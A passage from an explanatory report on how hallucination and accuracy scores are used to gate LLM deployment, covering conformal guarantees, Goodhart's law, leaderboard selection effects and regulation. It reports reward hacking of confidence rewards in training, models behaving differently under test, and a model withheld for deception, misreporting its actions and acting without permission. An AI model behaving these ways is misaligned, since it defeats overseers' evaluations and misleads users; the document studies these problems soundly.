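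Dong and Shinnou's experiments also depart from their proof, which divides δ among all the thresholds on the list. The experiments use the full δ for each threshold. This is valid if testing stops at the first failure, but the published algorithm continues testing after a failure. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover these results, although the measured error rates were below the target in nearly all settings.

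The guarantee also covers only what the grader marks as wrong. For TriviaQA, the grader was a program that accepted any answer whose wording met a cut-off of 0.6 for similarity to the reference. Such a check might well accept "The bridge opened in 1931" when the reference gives 1932.

A score can work much better on one subject than another. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measured how closely gates met target error rates between 5% and 30%. With semantic entropy as the score, gates for Llama 3.2 3B missed the targets by an average of about 4 percentage points on TriviaQA and 33 on a set of medical questions. If a gate released nothing at any target, the paper counts the model's overall error rate as the miss.

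### An average over similar cases

All these guarantees are averages. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that in conformal risk control, the average is taken over both the new question and the labelled sample. A developer has only one labelled sample, which may produce a threshold that is too lenient. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the rule to find gut polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels, the share missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits. But the standard deviation was 1.14 points, so many splits were above 10%. With learn-then-test, the chance that the labelled sample produces a threshold that is too lenient is at most δ.

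Both methods still average over questions, which can hide frequent errors on a subject such as drug interactions. If questions about that subject become more common, the overall error rate rises too. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions grouped by subject and difficulty. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, the error rate under a single threshold for all questions exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

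They then set a separate threshold for each group and tested all of them together. On science questions, this eliminated the violations for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, Qwen abstained on every question. Each group also needs enough labelled cases of its own, so a developer can't protect very small groups this way.

The guarantees require the cases in use to be *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, which in practice means that both come from the same source and nobody could tell from the data which came later. Suppose a gate releases wrong answers on 5% of questions, and then 10% of questions start to come from a new specialty in which the model is always confident and always wrong. The gate now releases wrong answers on 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5% of questions, and nobody could detect the change from the scores.

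Tests confirm that such failures are common. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examined guarantees for the factual accuracy of longer answers. With Llama 3.2 3B as the scorer, the guarantee frequently failed on all three question sets when the labelled cases came from a different source. Some scoring methods had seemed robust with Qwen3 4B as the scorer but did worse with Llama, so a developer can't assume that a method robust with one model will be robust with another.

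*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the question sets the same but varied the temperature and quantization of eight small models. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and quantization stores the network's numbers less precisely to save memory. Changing either can alter the scores enough to break the guarantee. A certificate therefore applies to one exact configuration, and someone who uses a model through a company's interface may never learn that the configuration has changed.

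If the developer knows how the mix of questions has shifted, a weighted version of conformal risk control can restore the guarantee. For example, if questions about drug interactions are twice as common in use as in the labelled set, the developer gives each labelled question about interactions twice the weight. This works only for types of question that the labelled set contains, and only if the model does as well on each type as before. Otherwise the developer needs new labels. Alves and Vermeersch also recommend that people keep reviewing a fraction of the high-confidence answers.

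### Zero errors in 75 questions

Some claims are about a whole system rather than a gate, and the most impressive ones report no errors. In a press release, the software company AINGENS (2026) announced "zero hallucinations" for MACg, its tool for medical writers. The company uploaded five clinical publications and asked 15 questions about each, on topics such as trial design, results and safety. A pharmacist compared the 75 responses with the publications and found no errors.

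A perfect result can still hide a real error rate, as the earlier example of 100 right answers in a row showed. In general, if errors are independent and occur at a rate of p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 75 questions, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/75), or 3.9%.

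| Independent cases without an error | Highest error rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Salem and colleagues found no violations of the error limit in 500 trials, but by the same reasoning they state that the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

The limit for MACg should be higher than 3.9%, because the 75 questions weren't independent. Fifteen questions about the same publication share its layout, tables and terminology. If the tool misreads a table, it may get several of them wrong, and if the paper is easy to read, it may get all 15 right. In the extreme case where the tool handles each publication either perfectly or badly, the test contains only five independent cases, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A more moderate assumption is a correlation of 0.2 between errors on the same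 publication. The effective number of cases is then

75/(1 + 14 × 0.2) ≈ 20

and the limit is about 14%. Nobody can estimate the real correlation from a test without errors.

The result also depends on one reviewer. If the pharmacist missed one error, the limit for 75 independent questions would rise from 3.9% to 6.2%. AINGENS acknowledges that this was a pilot with one system, one reviewer and no deliberately difficult questions. It plans larger tests with several reviewers and says human experts remain responsible for the final review.

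Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 if one error turns up. If the gate releases 60% of the answers, getting 3,000 released cases requires about 5,000 questions. At ten minutes per answer, an expert would need 500 hours to check the 3,000 cases, and a new version of the model needs a new test.

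## What happens when one score decides deployment?

The calculations behind a certificate assume that nobody trained or chose the model for its score on the test. Once that score decides deployment, developers have a reason to do both, and the score can improve without a matching fall in wrong answers, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider a regulator that cares about a goal G but can only observe a measure M. The regulator in effect uses M as a gate, accepting whatever has an M above some threshold. They describe four ways this can go wrong.

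In the *regressional* form, the measure is the goal plus noise, so a high score is partly luck. Suppose the true accuracy of the candidate models averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a 500-question test adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If both follow bell curves, a model that scores 85% has an expected true accuracy of

80 + 5 × 2²/(2² + 1.8²) ≈ 82.8%

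Every imperfect measure has this problem, though a longer test makes it smaller.

The *extremal* form occurs when a score is so unusual that its normal relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among models that answer most questions, a lower hallucination rate generally means fewer false answers. MiniCPM5-1B's 1% rate was far outside the range for those models because it hardly answered any questions.

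In the *causal* form, someone changes the score directly and leaves the goal as it was. Answers that a model repeats are more often right than answers that vary, largely because a model that has learned a fact will give the same correct answer each time. But a developer can also get consistency by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely token every time. Ten samples will then agree on almost everything, including the mistakes, so their agreement will no longer help anyone find errors.

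The *adversarial* form involves another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a story from colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A supplier allowed to choose its own grader has a similar opportunity, because a lenient grader can pass a model that a strict one would fail, as with the AI dental hygiene coach.

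Optimizing for a measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law and prove that which one occurs depends on how often the measure is far from the goal. If very large discrepancies are rare but not vanishingly rare, the highest scores will come mostly from them. Choosing the top scorer out of thousands is then riskier than accepting any model with a decent score.

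### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Scores influence models long before anyone uses them to decide deployment, because developers use them to choose training data and methods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that accuracy leaderboards therefore help hallucination persist. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

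Their argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that this stage produces false statements even if every training document is true. Any model that generates text can also serve as a judge of statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model is a poor judge, it must also generate many errors. Roughly,

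rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

where half of the judged statements are true and half are random errors. The exact version subtracts a term for miscalibration and another that is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern to learn for birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make up capital cities, which appear many times in the data. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless at predicting text.

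Later training could teach the model to decline questions about birthdays it hasn't learned. Ordinary accuracy grading discourages this, because a wrong answer scores no lower than declining, and even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first declines the remaining 300. The second guesses and gets 60 of them right, so it ranks higher, with 76% against 70%, even though it gave 240 false answers and the first gave none.

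Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. In the 2025 version of the paper, they also checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, an abstention could earn partial credit but might still score less than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

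They argue that adding another hallucination benchmark wouldn't change much as long as most of the scores developers care about reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state in each prompt the penalty for a mistake or the credit for abstaining, which they call an *open rubric*. The best strategy at every penalty is then to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. When the penalty is hidden, a model's rank depends on whether its level of caution happens to suit that penalty.

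Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rubric affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. This table shows the results on 4,326 SimpleQA questions when the prompt contained no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
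|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed two thirds of GPT-5's false answers but lowered its accuracy by seven percentage points. A developer judged by accuracy would leave it out. If the scoring deducted one point for each mistake, the safeguard would raise GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, so the developer would adopt it.

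With an open rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty above zero. At a penalty of zero, the researchers replaced the safeguard with a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This raised accuracy by one or two points, which shows that a second try helps a little but not that a model can abstain without losing points.

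### Objections to stated penalties

The proposal would still matter as models improve, because they would still face questions they could only guess at. According to OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable. For example, a larger model still couldn't reliably give someone's unlisted birthday.

Stating the penalty may also have little effect on models. It hardly changed the behavior of the ten models in the RiskEval study, and Moon found much the same in small open models. This makes the proposal a poor quick fix, but also a reason to test models this way, because varying the penalty reveals a failure that measuring accuracy alone would miss.

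Someone still has to choose the penalties for mistakes, and the right penalty depends on the harm a mistake would do. A wrong capacity limit for a lift could do far more harm than a wrong answer in a study guide. The 2025 paper argues that even arbitrary thresholds give a fair comparison if every prompt states them. That is true for ranking models, but a hospital would still need results at a threshold that suits its own risks.

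The two ways of writing the rule can also confuse readers because they create the same incentives but produce different scores. If each mistake subtracts 3 points, a model that never answers scores 0. If abstaining earns 75% credit instead, that model scores 75%, which could look like a pass.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold in real prompts. A model could therefore learn to answer cautiously when a prompt includes a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't. They also concede that sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstained is crude, since "I'd guess 1931" is a different claim from "1931". The absence of scoring rules in ordinary use seems the most serious of these objections for certification, because a certificate has to describe what the model does when the prompt doesn't state the stakes.

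Their argument also doesn't show how much of today's hallucination is due to leaderboards. To measure that, researchers would have to develop two copies of a model, optimizing one for accuracy and the other for a score with stated penalties for wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments on small models trained with different rewards.

### Gaming calibration

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how one obvious response, rewarding models for honest confidence as well, can go wrong. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Each answer came with a stated confidence c.

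Suppose the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. A right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². A model with an 80% chance of being right does best to say 80%, and then earns on average

0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × (−0.64) = −0.16

But if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence near 0, it earns about 0, because its low confidence is accurate. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. A gate based only on calibration has the same weakness. A model that got every question wrong with 0% confidence would have a calibration error and a Brier score of 0, better than the 0.1075 of model B, which was right 80% of the time.

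Adding 1 point for a right answer removes the incentive. The average reward for an honest answer becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

where p is the chance of being right. At 80% that is 0.64, while a deliberately wrong answer still earns at most 0. Averaged over a test, this reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score, which is 0.64 for model A and about 0.69 for model B.

The size of the bonus matters. Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the bonus at 1 makes the average reward for honest answers p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model therefore scores higher by getting hard questions wrong on purpose and answering easy ones properly.

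Tan and colleagues list three conditions that a reward must meet to rule out such behaviour:

- Higher confidence earns more if the answer is right and less if it is wrong.
- Whatever the chance of being right, stating exactly that chance earns the most on average.
- The average reward for an honest answer rises with the chance of being right, so the model always gains from trying its best.

They also prove a simpler test. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if

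f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c < 0

at every confidence c between 0 and 1, and if, as c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. For the pure Brier reward, both ratios are −2, so it meets the requirement on slopes. It fails at the bottom of the scale, where a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The bonus of 1 raises the right answer to 0 as well, which is just enough.

Averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalties over many thresholds gives a reward in the same family. So, at least in theory, training a model with stated penalties at a wide range of thresholds doesn't create a new way to cheat.

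### What happened in training

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, after training with four of the rewards. For the reading questions, Tan and colleagues removed two source passages at random, which made some questions much harder. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of math problems.

| Reward | Reading, easy | Reading, medium | Reading, hard | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, easy |
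|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, confidence ignored | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 75.5% | 53.1% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 for a right answer, doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 75.2% | 0% |
| 1 for a right answer, ordinary Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 74.8% | 51.1% |

With the pure Brier reward, the model almost completely stopped giving right answers. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on the reading questions was 16% lower on easy questions and 54% lower on hard ones than with training on correctness alone. The theory predicts this pattern, but the results in the other two columns match it less well. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath and destroyed performance on DeepMath, so we can't tell from an incentive to cheat whether a model will learn to cheat or how much.

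Some of the "deliberately wrong" replies were simply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grader counted as wrong, so the phrase may suggest more cunning than was involved. "Unknown" is an honest reply, but a model that gives it to questions it could have answered isn't much use.

Meeting the three conditions also doesn't guarantee good training. A model trained with another reward that meets them, a hybrid of the Brier score and a logarithmic penalty, scored only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems. All the models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn these tricks faster or respond differently.

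Models rewarded only for right answers were generally the most overconfident, while the Brier reward with the bonus produced well-calibrated confidence on BigMath at almost the same accuracy. This supports the claim that training for accuracy encourages bluffing, though the experiment tested training rewards, and a leaderboard influences developers less directly.

### Choosing the luckiest version

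A developer can pass a gate without training for the score at all. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and gives each of them the same number of questions, 500. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about

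80 + 1.87 × 1.79 ≈ 83.3%

If the gate requires 82%, a single version has about a 14% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 95%. The developer can then release a version that did score above 82% but is no better than the 19 discarded ones.

Real versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and luck adds less to the best score. If the correlation between the scores is ρ, the average gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation for five versions of a small Qwen model on two benchmarks combined. It was 0.46 when they treated each question as an independent draw and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in one of the benchmarks as the draws. In the example with 20 versions, the 3.3-point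 gain would fall to about 2.5 points with the lower correlation and about 0.9 with the higher.

Outsiders rarely know the correlation or the number of hidden versions, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could survive under different assumptions. In their main examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if its developer had tested only one version, so correcting for multiple versions hardly matters for most leads. One of the three remaining leads would also become unconvincing if the developer had tested just three versions.

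Selection also happens on the leaderboard, where readers pick the top entry out of many. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much this exaggerates the winner's score. They repeatedly draw smaller random sets of questions from a benchmark, rank the models on each set, and record how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. They then scale the average excess to the full number of questions.

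On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with a score of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The test can't determine the order of the 13 models in the leading group. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points.

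They checked the method by ranking models on half the questions and scoring the winners on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The exaggeration persists even when the questions are secret, because it comes from chance in which questions are sampled. For a certificate, the clean solution is to choose the model on one set of questions and measure its error rate on another.

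A developer who can submit to a benchmark repeatedly can raise their score without improving their model. For example, they can submit many sets of random answers, keep those that score above average, and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers score well on that test even though they all came from random guesses. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that this is harder when a leaderboard announces only new records, because most chance fluctuations in score stay hidden. Far more of them become visible if the leaderboard also reports the best entry under many different weightings of the questions. Detailed results by subject, which a buyer needs, may therefore make a test easier to game.

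### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case of hidden selection. The site uses people's votes between pairs of anonymous models to rate each one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many models privately and published only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 versions privately leading up to the release of Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

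The researchers, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, tried it themselves. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the site's operator, replied that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a developer who may keep the better of two noisy ratings still gains from the noise. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, private testing raised the best rating by about 100 points with 10 versions, according to one passage, and by about 50 points with 20 versions, according to another. Arena's stronger objection was that this gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about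 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

New votes correct the rating, but a lucky score on a benchmark of 500 fixed questions stays too high until someone writes new questions.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result, with no option to withdraw, and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) instead labelled a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough people had voted on the released model. It still let companies test several versions and withdraw them. The operator, since renamed Arena, kept both rules in its policy of 30 April 2026. That policy also covers models that appear on the site shortly before their general release, and requires the company to confirm in writing that the version it will release is identical to the one on the site.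 The changes deal with luck in the ratings, but outsiders still can't see how many versions a company tried.

### Training to please the grader

The requirement for identical models followed an incident in April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model Maverick on the site. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Users who had chosen Maverick for its rating were getting a different version from the one that was rated, and The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did significantly worse on the site.

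Singh and colleagues also measured how much a developer can gain by training on material that resembles the test. They trained copies of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little effect on other tasks.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't apply to its live site. But many benchmarks for hallucination and metacognition are also fixed sets of questions judged by a model, so the experiment may be a better guide to them than to Chatbot Arena. FINAL Bench, for example, gives 20% of its marks for admitting possible error in words. A developer could train a model to express doubt in the style that the judges score highly, and its score would rise whether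 or not the doubts appeared in the wrong answers.

A more basic problem is *contamination*, where test questions and their answers get into the training data. Suppose a model would get 60% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. The other scores improve too, but none of these gains carry over to questions the model hasn't seen. The model looks more consistent because it repeats memorised answers every time, and its confidence appears to track correctness better because it is confident in those answers and they are right.

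Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Public and secret questions

Results from AA-Omniscience, a hallucination benchmark with both public and secret questions, suggest that at least one kind of distortion is small there: inflation from models' prior exposure to the public questions. When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and secret questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

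If many developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have scored higher on those. The average difference is a better test of this than the correlation. A correlation can't detect an advantage that all models share, because adding 10 points to every public score would leave the correlation unchanged.

The two figures are good evidence against widespread, large gains from leaked public questions on this benchmark, but they don't rule out gains for some models. If leaks had added 10 points to the public scores of ten models, the average difference would have risen by only about 1.2 points, and a slightly harder set of public questions could hide that. If the standard deviation of the models' scores is 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 still allows a typical scatter of about 3 points around the line.

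A question whose answer had leaked to most developers would probably look too easy, so removing easy questions from version 1.1 may also have removed some contaminated ones before Artificial Analysis made the comparison.

Other distortions raise the scores on both parts and leave no gap to find:

| Distortion | Where the score rises | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised public questions | Public part | Large average gains are unlikely |
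| Choosing versions by their luck on the public part | Public part | Large average gains are unlikely |
| Training on similar questions, or training to abstain | Both parts | Nothing |
| A lenient grader, or one that a model has learned to please | Both parts | Nothing |
| Different behaviour during tests | Both parts | Nothing |
| Leaked secret questions | Secret part, or both | Little, if both parts leaked |

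Training on similar questions isn't necessarily cheating, because a model that learns more facts, or learns to decline questions it would get wrong, has improved at answering trivia. But the comparison can't show whether the model will avoid errors equally well in a patient's discharge letter, because both parts of the test use the same kind of question.

Secret questions can also leak. An evaluator testing a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's computers and trust the developer not to keep them for training. The result is also weak evidence about older benchmarks whose questions have been online for years. Because the published figures are averages over 86 models, a buyer considering one of them should compare that model's own scores on the two parts.

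## Who gates deployment on such scores, and what else could a gate require?

As of the end of 2026, neither European Union law nor US government guidance requires a minimum score for metacognition, self-consistency or hallucination. Some companies may use such scores as gates, since they can set gates privately. OpenAI held back a model in September because of test results, but those tests measured how the model behaved while carrying out tasks.

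### Declaring accuracy in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include some biometric systems and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. Article 15 covers accuracy. According to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, a system's accuracy should be appropriate to its purpose and the state of the art, and makers should declare the expected performance in the instructions for use.

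Requiring makers to declare a number is weaker than requiring them to reach one, and it lets them choose which number to declare. The maker of the invented model Y, which rarely answered, could declare its hallucination rate of 1%, even though a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that would explain how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how a company manages quality.

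The standard on accuracy is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for it, lists a project start date of 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. Such a standard could specify how makers should measure and report accuracy, but it's unlikely to set an acceptable error rate for questions about drug doses. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists a separate international standard on evaluating language-processing systems as still in development in July.

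According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a finished standard has legal force only after the Commission confirms that it reflects the law and the EU's Official Journal lists it. The law then presumes that a system meeting the standard complies with the duties the standard covers. By October, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini, which have their own chapter in the Act.

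### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST's voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST considers such tests especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they can't meet every evaluation objective. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it can help an evaluator produce a score but not decide what score is good enough.

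NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) moves further away from a single score. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Under the framework, an organisation decides what it needs to know about a system and then puts together its own set of tests. A hospital and a bank would therefore assess the same model differently, which suits their different risks but makes their results hard to compare.

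Voluntary tests can become a gate when a large customer requires them. NIST's AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. A developer that wanted to sell to the government would have a strong reason to do well on whatever tests the agency chose.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

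OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story on CNA, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said on 28 September that the model hadn't done well enough in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people want it to do. Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

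A model that reports an action it never took makes a false statement, so this test overlaps with hallucination. But trivia questions couldn't have exposed the problem, because checking the report requires a record of what the model did. The other failing, acting without permission, is closer to the control side of metacognition, since a model can have all the facts it needs and still fail to stop and ask.

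Press coverage gives no numerical pass mark. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety involves a trade-off and that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations. This comparison may have mattered as much as any fixed threshold.

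Comparing a new model with the last one is practical, since a developer can run both on the same test on the same day. But the comparison doesn't establish an error rate, and it can allow a slow decline. If the developer accepts a drop of one percentage point at each release because it could be noise, the score can fall five points over five releases.

### One average or several thresholds?

A gate that uses several scores needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a model gets 0.95 for accuracy, 0.95 for self-consistency and 0.50 for the ROC area of its confidence. The average is

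(0.95 + 0.95 + 0.50)/3 = 0.80

so the model passes a gate that requires an average of 0.80, but fails one that requires 0.80 on each score. Anyone who plans to use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check should prefer the second gate. With an ROC area of 0.50, the confidence is no help, however accurate the model is.

Separate thresholds also reject more sound models. If each of three independent tests wrongly fails 5% of sound models, the three together wrongly fail about 14% (1 − 0.95³), and ten such tests would fail about 40%. Test results are often correlated, for instance because evaluators calculate two of the scores from the same answers, so the figure for three tests will usually be between 5% and 14%.

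The evaluator can bring the total chance of wrongly failing a sound model back to 5% by limiting that chance to 1.7% on each of the three tests, but this requires lower pass marks. Suppose a sound model is right 80% of the time and each test has 500 questions. The pass mark then drops from 77.1% to 76.2%, and a weaker model that is right 74% of the time has a 13% chance of passing each test, up from 6%. Adding questions reduces both kinds of mistake but takes more work to write and grade.

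### A veto in legal work

Some failures are serious enough that no other result should make up for them. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains that Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, gives no partial credit in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). An agent completes a task only if its work meets every criterion. One task, which has 57 criteria, involves a fictional $458 million acquisition. The agent has to read eight important contracts and other documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo.

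Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* keeps this rule and adds the veto on hallucinations. A task gets no credit if the output contains even one "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors don't affect the score. The table shows five of the 15 highest-ranked entries in December 2026, all run at maximum effort.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
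|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any of the other 14 but came tenth. If its hallucinations fell on tasks at random, only e^−1.68 of its tasks, or 19%, would be free of them, and the veto would cancel the rest. The share would be higher if the hallucinations clustered in a few tasks. By the same calculation, 97% of Astra for Law's tasks would be free of hallucinations. It still scores only 20.8%, mostly because meeting every criterion is so hard. A model that met each of 57 criteria 94.4% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in fewer than 4% of tasks.

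Artificial Analysis uses the rule to rank models, so nothing has to pass it before release. A law firm could apply the same rule to each document before sending it to a client. The firm would release nearly everything Astra for Law wrote if it applied only the veto. If it also required documents to meet every criterion, it would hold back roughly four in five. Many of those might need only small fixes, since the average document met more than nine criteria in ten.

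A veto makes a grader's mistakes more serious. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of true statements as material hallucinations, and these mistakes are independent, a flawless memo with 50 statements has a 39% chance of getting no credit. The published counts include only flags that were upheld, so flags are apparently reviewed before the veto applies. A firm would need this review too, preferably by a lawyer.

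### Questions and graders the developer doesn't control

A gate could require testing on questions the developer has never seen. In July, NIST launched a similar programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks are in image analysis, so it doesn't yet help buyers of language models.

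Replacing questions also changes what a score means. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, most models' net scores fell although the models hadn't changed. A gate with a fixed pass mark would have started to reject models it used to accept. To avoid this, the evaluator can give a few reference models both the old and new questions and adjust the pass mark by the difference in their scores.

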